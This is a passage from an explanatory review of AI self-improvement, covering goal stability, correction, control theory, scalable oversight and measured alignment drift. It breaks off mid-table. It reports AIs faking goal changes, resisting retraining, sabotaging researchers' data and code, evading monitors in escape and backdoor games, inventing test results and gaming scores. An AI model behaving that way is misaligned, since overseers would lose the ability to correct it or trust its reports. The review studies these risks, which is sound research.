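Omohundro and Bostrom recognise that an agent sometimes has good reason to change its goals. Suppose two AIs would each gain 10 from a trade, but one has to deliver first and the other could then gain 15 by cheating. The first AI foresees this and refuses to trade, so neither gains anything. If the second AI rewrites itself to value keeping its promises and lets the first check the new code, the trade goes ahead, and the second AI gains 10 by the goals it had before the rewrite. Similarly, an agent might adopt a desire for revenge so that others take its threats seriously.

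Everitt's theorem doesn't apply here, because the other AI responds to the change of goals itself. Line 4 of the general argument also fails, although the agent still follows line 1 and judges the change by its present goals. An overseer who releases only AIs whose goals she approves of gives AIs a similar reason to change their goals. But if she can't inspect those goals reliably, an AI may do better by pretending to have changed its goals.

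### Improvements that damage learning

An agent may also keep its goal but lose the ability to learn how to achieve it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this the utility-learning tension in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. Their agent makes a change whenever it can prove, given its limited evidence, that the change immediately raises its utility. But the change may also make the agent so flexible that it can no longer learn anything from its evidence.

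In one example, an agent classifies points on a line as positive or negative according to the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of higher degree can change sign more often, so the agent raises the degree whenever this improves its score. With a degree of 19, it can fit any labelling of 20 points. If the labels came from coin tosses, the agent could get all 20 right but would still be right only half the time on new points.

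VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. It is *d* + 1 for polynomials of degree *d*. Learning theory guarantees that, with enough examples, a learner will probably come close to the best rule in its family, whatever process generates the examples. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if a fixed limit applies to the VC dimension of all the rules its changes could make available, taken together. Limiting each family separately isn't enough, because many simple families can together fit anything.

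Under one proposal, every change must pass two tests. The agent must do better by a set margin on separate data, and its flexibility must stay below a cap that depends on how much data it has. The second test is necessary because an agent that tries enough changes will pass the first by luck. For example, if 100 candidates guess at random on 20 yes-or-no questions, about two of them will get at least 15 right.

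This result concerns a guarantee that must hold for every possible source of data, and learning can still succeed without it. Large neural networks are flexible enough to memorise random labels, yet they often generalise well from real data. The agent in this result also considers only the immediate gain. Everitt's realistic agent would take into account the future harm from learning badly and reject the change if it could foresee that harm, but an agent that has overfitted its evidence would have difficulty doing so.

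### Would an AI choose not to improve itself?

An agent that wanted to keep its goals, and knew how easily it could lose them, might decide not to improve itself. The law professor Peter Salib argues that we should expect this of most AIs able to improve themselves (Salib (2024), *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*). People have reason to fear an AI more capable than they are, because nobody knows how to align it (make it share their goals). An AI that builds a more capable successor has the same reason for fear, as Gans had also argued.

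An AI does seem to have the advantage that it could give its successor its own objective function, the formula that scored its behaviour in training. Salib gives two reasons why this might not work. If the formula rewards each AI only for the paper clips it makes itself, the successor becomes a competitor. Even if both AIs share one formula, training may not produce the goal the formula describes. An AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal, while its successor finds casting more efficient and comes to value casting. The first AI would then regard its successor as a failure, even though the successor made more paper clips.

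This kind of mistake occurs in practice. In an experiment that Salib describes, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce, and rewarded it only for opening chests. They then put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests. The AI collected every key before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

An AI's behavior would depend on the order in which it gained three abilities: seeing the risk, improving itself and aligning its successor. If it can see the risk and improve itself but can't align its successor, it will pause. Salib thinks this case is the most likely, because most people can understand the risk, only a few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off once AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

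The AI might solve the alignment problem, however. Salib replies that if aligning AI were easier than improving it, people would be about to solve alignment too, since they can already improve AI. This assumes that alignment is equally hard for people and AI. But an AI could improve itself in small steps and compare each version with the last, whereas people have to align a mind that may be very unlike their own. The AI could then find a method that worked for its successor but didn't help people align AI. That would be dangerous, because an AI with goals that people don't share could improve itself without losing those goals.

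The goals may also be easy to copy. An AI can give itself better tools, write better instructions or run more copies of itself without changing its trained network. Salib answers that an exact copy will be a rival if its goal refers to itself, as in "maximise the metal that I bend". That is possible, but training doesn't obviously teach an AI to favour one running copy over another with the same weights. He also considers faster hardware, and accepts that it would pose a fairly low risk to the AI's goals. But he thinks a mind running much faster could still develop new priorities, and that people would have a better chance of noticing such a project, since it might require building a chip factory. Better tools and instructions would be much harder to notice.

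Finally, waiting has its own risks. Suppose an AI sees a 30% chance of achieving its goals if it builds a successor now. Waiting would raise the chance to 60%, but only if people don't first replace it with a model that has other goals. It should build the successor now if it thinks replacement is more than 50% likely. Rival AIs add to the pressure, since selection favours those that don't wait. Salib hopes that AIs could agree to hold back, because there might be only a few of them and they might be able to read one another's code. But their agreement would not bind the many AIs that came later.

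Salib's prediction hasn't had a fair test yet. AI systems can explain the risk and already do much of the work of building their successors, and METR's estimates suggest that progress at Anthropic has sped up. But these systems work under human direction, and it isn't clear that they have lasting goals that a successor could threaten. Salib also excludes AIs that people use as tools to improve other AIs, which describes much of what happens now. His argument is a good reason to doubt that every capable agent will improve itself as fast as it can. Whether a particular agent would hold back depends on how it weighs the risk to its goals against what it would lose by waiting.

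### Stable goals and correction

Goal stability makes an agent's future easier to predict. An overseer who knows that a realistic agent wants to win at chess can expect all its successors to want this too, even if she can't foresee any of their moves. If the agent's goals changed with every rewrite, she would have to work them out again each time.

The same stability makes a wrong goal hard to correct. Line 5 of the argument applies whether the agent or a person makes the change, and Everitt and colleagues accept that a realistic agent would resist if its designers tried to replace a badly specified utility function. Even an agent that did not dislike its designers would resist, because from its point of view they would be creating a successor that pursued something else.

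The problem can return even if designers try to avoid it by letting the agent learn its goals gradually. If each lesson replaces the agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to stop the lessons and keep its current function. A better approach may be to give the agent a fixed goal of doing what people want and have it treat each lesson as evidence about what that is, so that learning serves the goal it already has. The agent would still resist a correction it judged to be mistaken about what people want.

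An agent may also become impossible to correct even if it never resists correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes a learner that responds both to success at its task and to human correction. Suppose each time the learner rewrites itself, its performance improves slightly and the effect of corrections halves. After ten rewrites, a correction has less than a thousandth of its original effect, although the agent may still pass every test of its current behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring how much a set of corrections changes the agent, and reserving part of its capacity for learning from them. They support the idea with a small simulation and do not claim to have shown it in deployed systems.

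Salib's reluctant AI would also be hard to correct. If it won't retrain itself because its goals might change, it has the same reason to avoid retraining by people. Salib suggests that such AIs might spoil researchers' data and add bugs to their code to stop people from building anything more capable. He regards this as possible protection against superintelligence, but people would also have lost control of the AIs they already had.

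## Can a weaker controller steer a stronger system?

Weak controllers often steer strong systems. A rider can turn a horse seven times her own weight, and a cheap thermostat can hold the temperature of a large building. But the horse has been trained to follow the reins, and an AI that protects its goals might not cooperate. In the 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, identified a minimum requirement that any controller must meet, however strong or clever.

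### Requisite variety

Suppose gusts of wind push a crane's load off its line by a whole number of centimetres from 0 to 15, with all 16 distances equally likely. The operator sees how far the load has moved and can push it back by 0, 1, 2 or 3 cm. She wants it to end up in the same place every time, but the best she can do is leave it in one of four places, at 0, 4, 8 or 12 cm from the line. If a gust moves the load 7 cm, for example, she pushes it back 3 cm, leaving it at 4 cm.

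No rule for choosing her pushes would do better. With 16 disturbances and four responses, she has to use some response for at least four different disturbances, and those four will leave the load in four different places. Ashby called the number of distinguishable possibilities their variety, and often measured it in bits by taking the logarithm to base 2. The disturbances here have 4 bits of variety and the responses have 2 bits, so at least 2 bits remain in the outcome. In general,

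*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

This is the law of requisite variety. Unlike the theorems of computability, it applies even to tiny finite systems. The limit doesn't depend on the controller's intelligence, so a more intelligent controller with the same four pushes would also leave the load in at least four places. But a more intelligent system can usually do more different things, and a self-improving one can do things that nobody anticipated. So the law seems to put a weaker overseer at a disadvantage.

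However, the law assumes that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Suppose the gusts come from 16 directions but produce only four displacements, of 0, 1, 2 or 3 cm. Then 2 bits of variety disappear before the operator does anything, and her four pushes can bring the load back to the line every time. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* allows for this by subtracting a term, *K*, for buffering. It gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. An off switch is a more useful example for an overseer, because it has the same result whatever the computer was doing, provided the computer can't disable it.

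An overseer may also not care about every difference between outcomes that matters under the law. If the operator's pushes were 0, 4, 8 and 12 cm instead, she would still leave the load in four different places, but they would be 0, 1, 2 and 3 cm from the line. If anything within 3 cm is good enough, she has complete control. An overseer who wants to keep an AI within a few limits therefore needs much less variety than one who wants to dictate everything it does.

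The crane operator also has to see what she is responding to. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies Ashby's law to AI agents and points out that a controller needs enough variety both in its actions and in its internal picture of the situation. The smaller of the two sets the limit. If the operator had 16 pushes but an instrument with only four readings, she would again leave the load in at least four places. Information also has to reach the controller fast enough. If disturbances bring 4 bits of new variety every minute and an overseer's reports carry only 3, at least 1 bit a minute goes uncorrected. People overseeing a fast AI are probably limited more by how fast they receive information than by how many actions they could take.

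### Does a controller need a model?

Conant and Ashby (1970) make a stronger claim in their title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If this were true in the ordinary sense of "model", a weaker overseer would struggle to steer a stronger system, because she can't fit a full model of a larger mind into her own.

They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy is variety weighted by probability, so it is low when one outcome is much more common than the others. The theorem says that the response of the simplest optimal regulator depends only on the state of the system. The proof is short:

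1. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes.
2. Make it give more often the response whose outcome is already more common overall. The outcomes become more uneven, which lowers their entropy. (For two outcomes, going from 60–40 to 70–30 lowers it from 0.97 to 0.88 bits.)
3. But an optimal regulator already has the lowest possible entropy. So in any given state, all the responses it uses must lead to the same outcome.
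4. It can therefore keep one of these responses for each state and drop the rest, and its results will be just as good.

The regulator is a "model" only in the sense that it has a fixed response to each state of the system. The crane operator counts as a model if she pushes a load back by 7 cm whenever it is 7 cm off. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator that copies its input would count too. He also points out that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, which an overseer lacks. Conant and Ashby say that some equally good regulators are not models, but dismiss these as unnecessarily complex.

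Wentworth's repair uses a regulator that gets its information in two stages. For example, a doctor takes a patient's history in the morning, doesn't yet know which decision she will face in the afternoon, and can keep only short notes. Suppose the possible decisions are varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities for the illnesses would lead her to choose differently on at least one decision. Then the shortest notes that still let her decide optimally must record how probable each illness is, given the history, which is a model in the ordinary sense. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* removes another restriction, that the system's state and the regulator's response must determine the outcome exactly.

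Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, partly because researchers have built many simple artificial creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model. They start with a set of acceptable states, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25°C. An agent counts as a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its environment stay in this set forever. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates as its sensory input changes. But these beliefs may be trivial. If a heater always runs at the same power and this happens to keep the room within the acceptable range, its only "belief" may be that the temperature is acceptable.

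None of these results implies that an overseer must be able to reproduce an AI's thinking. Her model needs to contain the distinctions that affect what she should do, and there may be few of these. Wentworth's doctor is still a fair comparison, because an overseer usually has to study a system before she knows which decisions she will have to make about it.

Self-improvement adds another difficulty. Conant and Ashby's proof assumes that the probability of each state of the system stays the same. They comment that if the probabilities change slowly, the best regulator is still a model of the system, but the model has to change with it. The overseer of a self-improving AI therefore has to keep updating her model of the AI, and the theorem does not cover cases where the AI changes faster than she can learn.

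### What feedback can do without a forecast

Feedback lets a controller control a system with a poor model of it, or with none. If a ball on a line is pushed one unit left or right at random at every step, it will typically be about 100 units from where it started after 10,000 steps. If a controller moves the ball halfway back to its starting point before each push, the ball will typically be only 1.2 units away, however long this goes on. The ball's position is then quite predictable, even though the controller can't forecast any of the pushes.

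Conant and Ashby call control by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because something has to go wrong before the controller reacts. Their example is a cow in an icy wind. A centre in her brain makes her muscles and liver produce more heat if her blood cools. But the nerves in her skin detect the wind earlier, and her blood gets warmer without cooling first. A regulator that responds to causes in this way can in principle be perfect. Yampolskiy quotes a related argument that a regulator that responds only to errors can't be perfect, because keeping the error at zero would remove the information it relies on.

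This is a good reason to watch for causes as well as errors, but imperfect control is often good enough. The ball never stays exactly in place, which doesn't matter if 1.2 units is close enough. The argument matters when even one error would be too many, so the first requirement for feedback is that the overseer can reverse errors. If an AI copies itself onto computers she can't reach, no later correction will undo that error.

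The controller must also be able to see the system's errors, and looking at how the system reaches its answers, as well as at the answers themselves, helps with this. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites an experiment in which feedback on each step of a model's mathematical reasoning worked significantly better than feedback on the final answer alone.

Finally, the controller has to correct deviations faster than they grow. Suppose that a self-improving AI deviates slightly from its intended behaviour, that the deviation grows by 50% in each generation, and that each inspection removes 40% of it. With an inspection in every generation, the deviation changes by a factor of 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 each time, and only 12% of it is left after 20 generations. With the same inspection in only every second generation, the factor per inspection is 1.5² × 0.6 = 1.35, and after 20 generations the deviation is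 20 times as large as at the start.

| Generations between inspections | Share of the deviation that each inspection must remove to stop it growing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 10 | 98% |

An overseer who inspects once a month could therefore lose control even if she does her job as well as before. If the AI goes from one new generation a month to one a week, she has to remove about 80% of the deviation at each inspection to keep control, instead of 33%.

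Late information can also make an overseer correct errors she has already dealt with. Suppose a deviation stays at 10 unless someone corrects it, and she subtracts the whole deviation she sees, but her readings are one generation old. The deviation then runs 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 and repeats that cycle forever. If she subtracts only a quarter of each reading, it settles down. But if the deviation doubles in each generation and her readings are still one generation old, subtracting any fixed fraction or multiple of the reading won't bring it under control.

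A model of the system would help the overseer here. If she knows that the deviation doubles and remembers her own corrections, she can use the last reading to work out the current deviation and cancel all of it except errors that have arisen since. The faster a system changes, the less she can rely on feedback alone and the more she needs to understand the system, but fast change also makes it harder to understand.

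### Oversight across a capability gap

An AI might also try to hide its errors. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker language models can oversee stronger ones that do. In each of four games, a "Guard" tries to detect or stop a "Houdini", whose instructions are to get past it:

- In **Mafia**, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them off, one each night.
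- In **Debate**, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks one.
- In **Backdoor Code**, a model hides a fault in a program, which must still pass its normal tests, and another model inspects the code.
- In **Wargames**, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays its monitor. A third model narrates events and rules on whether the AI got out.

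Engels and colleagues took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. It uses Elo ratings, a system from chess, in which a player who is *g* points weaker than its opponent wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^(*g*/400))

A player rated 400 points below its opponent should win about one time in eleven. Each model also received separate ratings in each game for overseeing and for evading oversight. The table gives the estimated success rate of oversight when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points higher than the Guard's.

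| Game | What improved with general ability | Success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides, but detection more than deception | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judging, but not persuading | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides, but hiding faults more than finding them | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Monitoring, but hardly escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is much higher than the others partly because a judge who tossed a coin would get 50%. The estimates come from lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to the results, and they assume that the overseer uses the best possible number of intermediate overseers. Success generally falls further as the gap widens.

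These games differ greatly from real oversight. The Houdinis deceived because someone told them to, and they were only playing the role of an AI that escapes. The backdoors were often obvious to people. More capable models wrote more backdoors that worked, but the working ones were no better at fooling the Guard. The players were models of the GPT-4o generation, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

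The finding that the outcome depends heavily on the task seems more likely to last. Engels and colleagues recommend tasks that favour the overseer from the start, and in which extra intelligence helps the overseer more than the system it oversees. An overseer who can choose how an AI works, for example by requiring it to write code in small, well-documented pieces, has some influence over these features of the task even if she can't change the gap in intelligence.

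The controller also has to use her ability to oversee the system. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a research process needs and how much it gets. A company may have the experts and monitoring tools for thorough oversight but not use them, because of cost or negligence. Automation can narrow the gap because AI can help review work, but it can also widen the gap because AI produces more work that needs review.

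### Training a stronger model on a weaker one's judgements

An overseer would have less to catch if she could train a stronger system to behave well. But she would have to train it on her own judgements, and some of these will be wrong. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem by using weak models in place of the human. They fine-tuned strong models on the weaker ones' answers to see whether the strong models would merely learn to copy the mistakes.

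Students can do better than their teachers. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers. For example, a teacher might get 60% of questions right, and its student might get 90% after training on correct answers. If the student gets 75% after training on the teacher's answers instead, it has recovered 0.5 of the gap. *Trust Functions* (2026), a review of the later work, reports that students usually score well below 1.

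A student can beat its teacher because it doesn't copy the teacher perfectly. Researchers have attributed this to the student's greater capacity, or to stopping training before the student has absorbed all the teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a student with the same capacity as its teacher. If the student sees only a limited number of the teacher's answers, it can't reproduce the teacher exactly.

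Whether this helps depends on the kind of mistake the teacher makes. If a teacher gets 20% of answers wrong at random, a student that looks for a simple rule may well find the correct one, because the errors follow no pattern. But if the teacher is wrong whenever a long answer hides a flaw, a capable student can learn that pattern. A weaker overseer will probably make many systematic mistakes like this, because she goes wrong where she can't follow the reasoning. *Trust Functions* adds that confident errors in the teacher's labels can do far more damage when the student meets unfamiliar cases.

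*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) looks for cases in which the strong model is confidently wrong and the weak model overseeing it is uncertain. These cases are especially dangerous because the weak model's judgment gives no firm basis for rejecting the strong model's answer.

One remedy is to ignore the weak model when it is likely to be wrong. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model identifies the questions on which it doesn't need the weak model's answers. This improved results in all the experiments, but it also lets the strong model decide when to use those answers. A model that wanted to avoid correction could claim to know the answer, and the paper acknowledges that its method might not be robust against deception.

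The highest score so far came in 2026, from research done by AI agents. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two people recovered 0.23 of the gap after seven days, and that a team of Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days. The teacher and student were small, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters respectively. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. Anthropic says the agents also found unexpected ways to cheat on the scoring.

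A more basic limit of such scores is that researchers can calculate how much of the gap a student has recovered only because they have the correct answers. If a system knew more than anyone else, nobody would have those answers, and an overseer might not be able to tell a student that had learned its teacher's mistakes from one that had avoided them.

### Can each generation oversee the next?

If oversight works only across small gaps in capability, people could try overseeing an AI slightly more capable than themselves, which would oversee a slightly more capable one, and so on. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an early version from 2018, called recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems trained to predict human preferences help to train more capable systems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports something like one step of this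 process, in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to avoid ten known faults, though this doesn't show that the resulting model was safe in general.

Engels and colleagues work out when such a chain is better than a single overseer. Every link has to hold, so the chance of success is the product of the chances for each link. In the simplest case, extra ability helps both sides equally. Let *D* be the total gap in Elo points, *n* the number of links, and *a* the overseer's advantage over a system of equal general ability. Each overseer then faces a system that is effectively *D*/*n* − *a* points stronger, and the chain succeeds with probability

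[1/(1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *a*)/400))]ⁿ

For a total gap of 1,000 points, this gives:

| Links | Overseer's advantage of 800 | Advantage of 400 | No advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 3% | 0.32% |
| 2 | 72% | 13% | 0.28% |
| 6 | 86% | 25% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 77% | 8% | almost 0% |

A chain of overseers helps a great deal if overseeing is much easier than evading oversight at equal ability. If it isn't, adding links makes oversight more likely to fail. Too many links do harm even in the favourable case, because an overseer with an 800-point Elo advantage over an equally able system still fails about 1% of the time, and each link adds another chance of failure.

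A chain of self-improvement has no obvious last link, so the risk of failure must shrink from one link to the next, as it must when a single mind keeps modifying itself. To halve that risk at each link, the overseer's advantage would have to grow by about 120 points per link. This requires intelligence to help overseers more than it helps the systems they oversee. Results from three of the four games suggested that it does, but those from Backdoor Code suggested that it helps the overseen systems more.

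Repeating the process adds to the risk. Engels and colleagues propose a "control half-life", the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to one half, assuming any failure is permanent. If a company runs one chain a year and each has an 86% chance of success, the half-life is under five years. The company could lengthen it by making each chain more reliable or by running chains less often.

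The formula also assumes that a system that fails to get past its overseer can then be trusted to oversee the next. But catching a model once, or finding nothing wrong with it, doesn't make it trustworthy. The overseers may also share blind spots, especially if each AI trains its successor, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive a judge. People could guard against this by giving the overseers different designs and training data, and by checking some later generations themselves.

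Control also depends on what each overseer compares its successor with. Suppose every overseer accepts a successor whose standards differ from its own by at most one unit. Every check could succeed, and the hundredth successor could still differ from the first system by 100 units. If each overseer instead accurately compared its successor with the original standard, the difference would never exceed one unit. But someone would have to write that standard so that it still made sense for a more capable system a hundred generations later, and each overseer would need time to apply it before the next generation arrived.

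## What happens to behaviour and safety when AI systems modify themselves?

Alignment drift is a gradual change, over rounds of self-modification, away from the goals or limits a system began with. An overseer could look for it by comparing every successor with the original standard. Theory can show how drift might arise but not how often it does. Since 2025, researchers have let AI systems rewrite their own code, memories, tools and instructions, and have measured the effects on the systems' behaviour.

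### Tests in place of proofs

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. The system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding problems, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then gives the new version a coding test and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

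Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and had begun to make several attempts at a problem and let a model choose the best one. The gains extended beyond a single model or test. When the researchers switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

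Self-improvement contributed to the gains, because progress soon slowed when the original agent wrote every change. The archive also helped, because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents. An overseer who allowed only changes that raised the score would have rejected two of the changes that led to the best agent.

In a second experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave the system 150 rounds to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After very long exchanges, the model sometimes described tests it had never run and invented their results. To catch false reports, the researchers attached special markers to real tool uses and checked whether the model copied these markers into its ordinary text. Some agents made real progress, but at least one raised its score without solving the underlying problem. Such cheating was more common when the agents could see the code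 that calculated the score.

This can happen without any agent intending to cheat. The archive favours whatever scores well. A detector that checks for markers will show success whether the false reports have stopped or merely no longer contain markers, and only someone who reads the logs can tell which has happened.

### Habits that no test rewards

The researchers saw no sign of harmful behaviour in their evolved coding agents. But coding benchmarks give no credit for refusing a dangerous request, so an agent could lose the habit of refusing without lowering its score. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested for such losses in systems that changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow.

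The experiments on weights included models that set themselves coding problems and trained on their own attempts to solve them. Every model became less safe, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually over runs of 200 training steps, with a test every ten steps. Brief safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the coding training. Safety probably declined because the same weights support both coding and refusing, so training for one can disturb the other, and a coding score doesn't reward the model for recovering its safety.

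Safety also declined in systems whose weights never changed. In one experiment, a coding model with 480 billion parameters worked through software problems for three rounds and saved notes on useful strategies. In another, a search procedure spent 20 rounds improving the workflow of a smaller model. The table shows how both systems responded to requests for harmful code. The last column shows the effect of a simple remedy, which was to tell the first system that its notes were only for reference and to tell the second to consider safety when choosing an answer.

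| System | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved notes | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Saved notes | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| New workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| New workflow | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new, seemingly harmless workflow generated three answers and picked the best, but the selection step tended to prefer detailed code, even when it was malicious. If the three attempts were independent and the system refused only when all three did, the refusal rate would fall from 36.3% to 0.363³, or 4.8%, which is close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so the match may be partly luck. Still, the example shows that a system can become much less safe without any change in the model's own tendency to refuse.

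Safety can also decline suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent with a growing memory stayed safe until round 60. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. An observer could have extrapolated the slow decline in the weight experiments, but the first 50 rounds of this simulation showed no sign of the change.

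Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models manually written records of which past actions had earned good feedback. Following these records led the models to act against the interests of users or the business in an average of 71.8% of cases, compared with none when they had no records. In one case, a medical agent offered only reassurance and breathing exercises to a user who had been shot.

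The results on tools are weaker evidence of drift. When agents looked at popular software projects containing malicious code that the researchers had hidden, even the best model rejected them only 7.28% of the time. This is poor security, but there is no evidence that the models had been more careful before. When the researchers told the same model to check for safety first, it rejected the projects 69% of the time.

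### Faults that successors inherit

A self-modifying system can keep an unsafe change after the tasks that prompted it are gone. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on Hyperagents, a system that can rewrite both its working agent and its own improvement procedure. Researchers planted tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which a program can't verify in the usual way. The system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

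Later versions of a system can inherit faults without an attacker's involvement, even after tests have exposed those faults. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, language models repeatedly edited small programs that decide whether an action is permitted. The original program looks up the user's permission before every protected action. Another version saves lookups by remembering the answer and checking again only when the user's access token has a new version number. Programs like this passed every test. The researchers then changed the rules so that someone could withdraw permission elsewhere without changing the version number. The version that relied on the remembered answer kept acting without permission, while the original remained correct.

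GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 24 optimised programs by that point, and 22 of them became unsafe. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to miss permitted work, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct. The researchers then gave every system the new rules and new tests, and ran six more rounds under four policies. The table shows how many of the 72 programs were unsafe at the end.

| Which program had to pass the new tests | Unsafe on the main tests | Unsafe on new combinations of events |
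|---|---|---|
| Neither, so old scores still counted | 22 | 23 |
| Only the one that the editor would revise next | 22 | 23 |
| Only the one that would run | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Checking the program that the editor would revise next didn't help, because the unsafe program continued to run. A related experiment used the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive functions and those of another search system. With the old scores, 22 of 48 runs selected an unsafe program after 100 rounds, although the archive in each of those runs contained a correct one. In a 60-round comparison with updated scores, none of the programs was unsafe on the main tests, but three were unsafe on the new combinations.

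A system also needs a rule for what to do when every candidate fails. In 14 such cases, keeping the current program left the system running unsafely every time, while restoring the original program always made it safe. When editors tried to repair 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds, compared with only one when they worked from the original program, though most of this difference came from a single editor model.

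These experiments use artificial tasks that define permission exactly, and the testers knew the correct answers. An overseer of a general AI would rarely know so precisely that the rules had changed. Still, the results show that detecting a fault is separate from stopping it, even when a correct replacement already exists.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A successor can also inherit traits through training data that seems unrelated to them. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain sequence and trained a second model on the rest. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning.

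Harmful traits can pass from one model to another in the same way. When the first model had learned to behave badly from training on insecure code, about 10% of the second model's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for control models. This happened even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect appeared reliably only when both models came from the same base model, or from base models with closely related weights. Showing the second model the numbers in a prompt, without training it on them, did not produce the effect. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain these results. Suppose two networks start with the same weights and the first then changes slightly. A small enough step of training the second to imitate the first's outputs will not move its weights further from the first's,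 and will generally move them closer, whatever inputs the training uses.

A self-improving system can often meet the condition easily, because it may train a new version of the same base model on text that its current version wrote. An overseer who finds nothing wrong in that text should therefore not conclude that the successor will be safe. She also needs to test the model that wrote it. Starting each successor from a different base model would probably block most of this transmission, but the successor could still learn traits that appear openly in the data.

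### When a system judges its own changes

In most of these experiments, an external test decided which changes to keep. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) let the models decide. Six models started with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation) and could rewrite it repeatedly. Each model tried out its drafts in conversations with another copy of itself, then adopted a draft, rejected it or declared that it had finished. In some runs the model had no assigned goal. In others it was asked to make itself happier, or to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. The study included 54 runs, each normally limited to 20 rounds.

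The values the models wrote down were fairly stable. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs, and no model adopted a value that favoured deception or the pursuit of power. The wording was less stable, and in 22 of the 54 runs a later prompt dropped an earlier prompt's vocabulary for at least one of four core values, such as honesty or safety.

However, the models' weights never changed. Most of what a model values presumably comes from its training, so each new prompt was written by a model with the same values as before. Stroganov found that five of the models wrote prompts closer to the values they expressed without self-modification than to any other model's values. These results are therefore little evidence about an agent that can change the part of itself that holds its values.

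Stroganov then tested whether the changes in the runs that asked for a better version were improvements. A model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced each. If its choice changed when the answers appeared in the opposite order, Stroganov counted the two answers as indistinguishable. The sixth model, Gemini-3 Pro, was no longer available for this test.

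| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
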